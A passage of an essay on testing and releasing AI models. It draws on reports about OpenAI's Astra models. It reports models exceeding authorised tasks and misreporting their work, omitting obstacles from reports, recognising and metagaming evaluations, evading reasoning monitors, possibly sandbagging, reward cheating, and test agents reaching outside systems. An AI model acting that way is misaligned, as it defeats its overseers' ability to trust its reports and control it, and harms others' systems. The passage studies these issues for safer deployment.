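AI developers also set their own release rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model needs safeguards even during development, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached this level, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because OpenAI took the extra precautions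 before anyone had shown the danger to be real.

A model at the Critical level can still be released. OpenAI released two such models with safeguards, GPT-6 Astra in September and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra in October. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed because of how it behaved.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. This persistence may be related to the model exceeding its authorisation,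 since an agent that keeps trying has more chances to go past a limit.

These tests were validation in the proper sense, because they checked whether people could safely hand over work the model was able to do. They also show that one version's results may mean little for the next. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a rate of 0 percent, against 48 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Less than a month later, concern about staying within scope was one of the reasons for shelving Astra's successor.

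The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports a related weakness: when GPT-6.2 describes its work, it leaves out obstacles it met more often than GPT-6 Astra does. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the shelved model, but Jain didn't put a number on the bar for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether that bar changed. A published limit on how often a model may misreport its work would let them check.

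### When a model recognises a test

Test results predict a model's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised the company's existing evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72 percent. A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. But if it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised one, only about eight of 3,000 clean results would be evidence of how it behaves in use. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would then be about 30 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

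Some models reason openly about how they will be graded. In one example from OpenAI, a model answering a survey about seeking power wrote that it wanted to pass, and looked for the answer that would be marked correct. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and warns that it complicates oversight. A good answer given to get a good grade is weak evidence of what the model would do when it isn't being graded.

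The problem seems to be growing. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning may therefore underestimate how often it recognizes one. In tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI found little progress, while an outside evaluator found a large improvement. thezvi suspects that the model underperformed there too, consciously or not. That is possible, but differences in the test questions could also explain the disagreement.

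One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation closely recreates the conditions of real use, and Digital Today reports that it sharply reduced how often models recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI says its forecasts were off by a factor of ten or more for only one kind of misbehaviour, a way in which GPT-5.4 cheated for reward. But a factor of ten is a large margin of error if the decision to release a model depends on the forecast.

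### When a test does harm

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In 2026, models being tested at more than one company reached real systems that belonged to others. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until a week later. It then paused new training for two weeks, monitored agents more closely and isolated its test environments more strictly.

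Detecting a problem quickly is not enough if stopping the model takes hours. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, Mint reports. An agent that acts every few seconds could take thousands of actions in that time. A monitor that can stop a run by itself would shorten the delay, but it would also stop some runs needlessly.

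A test needs its own hazard analysis before it starts. The testers should ask what the model could reach if its isolation failed, which passwords and permissions it holds, and who can stop it at any hour. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it acts as its developers intend, before employees use it internally. The company also cut off internet access before it resumed training its most capable models, according to Bloomberg.

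A model connected to real websites has fewer clues that it is in a test, but it can do more damage. A sealed environment with three fake websites prevents that damage but is easy to recognise as a test. Testers can build more convincing copies of real services inside the sealed environment, or have the model continue from recordings of past work using simulated tools. Both take more work than a simple test, and neither reproduces every situation the model will encounter after deployment.

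### Releasing in stages

Because every pre-release test leaves something out, many developers release a model to a few users first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before subscribers. It also restricts what each group may do. The company acknowledges that its default limits on GPT-6.2's help with risky cybersecurity requests are strict enough to hamper some legitimate research.

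A small first stage of a rollout can reveal only common failures. If a service sends 1 percent of its million daily queries to the new model for three days and nobody finds a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or 100 failures a day at full traffic. The developer should decide before each stage how long it will last and what result would reverse it, so that the results determine whether the rollout continues.

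The shuttle's builders could start by running five shuttles, each with an attendant, for 10 hours a day. At a total of 500 encounters a day, they would collect the 18,000 they need in 36 days. Whenever an attendant brakes, the builders have to work out whether the detector had already seen the pedestrian, because otherwise some misses would go uncounted, especially on shuttles with the most careful attendants.

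Staged release depends on monitoring to detect failures, but there is little evidence that it does. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals, including vendors' own claims. No source covered a whole production system, from incoming data to the effect on users, and a monitor on the model alone could easily have missed Anthropic's routing bug.

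### Which changes cancel earlier evidence?

Every piece of evidence concerns a particular version of the model under particular conditions. A change to the model can invalidate that evidence, and so can a change in conditions alone.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Proofs, failure rates, overlap with the backup | All of it |
| Lower-precision weights, a new chip or a new compiler | Proofs, timing, accuracy on that hardware | The proofs and timing tests; a comparison with the old outputs |
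| A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a language model) | Rates of refusal, error and misconduct | The behavioural tests |
| A new tool or permission for an agent | The hazard analysis and severity estimates | Both, plus tests of whole tasks |
| New routing between servers | Evidence that users get the tested model | Evaluations on the live system |
| A new town, season or group of users | Failure rates | A fresh sample from the new conditions |
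| A larger fleet with the same helpers | Evidence that the fallback has enough capacity | The emergency drill |

Giving a model a new tool deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a shop lets its refund agent send payments to new bank accounts, the model's error rate may stay the same while its worst possible error becomes far more expensive. The safety case built on the old error rate is then no longer valid, even though the rate is still correct.

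The AI Act includes a legal version of this rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system continues to learn in use. This exemption gives providers a reason to decide in advance how much a model may change before they retest it.

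Companies that rent a model from another developer may not know when the developer changes it. They can ask for a fixed version and run some of their own tests every day, although a set of tests small enough to run daily will miss rare failures.

Developers often rerun old tests after an update, which engineers call regression testing. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) from earlier rounds of testing. Such tests catch the return of known failures with little effort, and newer models sometimes do worse than older ones. In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra had, Infobae reports, and OpenAI adjusted their refusal limits in response. The old tests would not include a new kind of jailbreak, so developers have to search for unknown failures again with each version.
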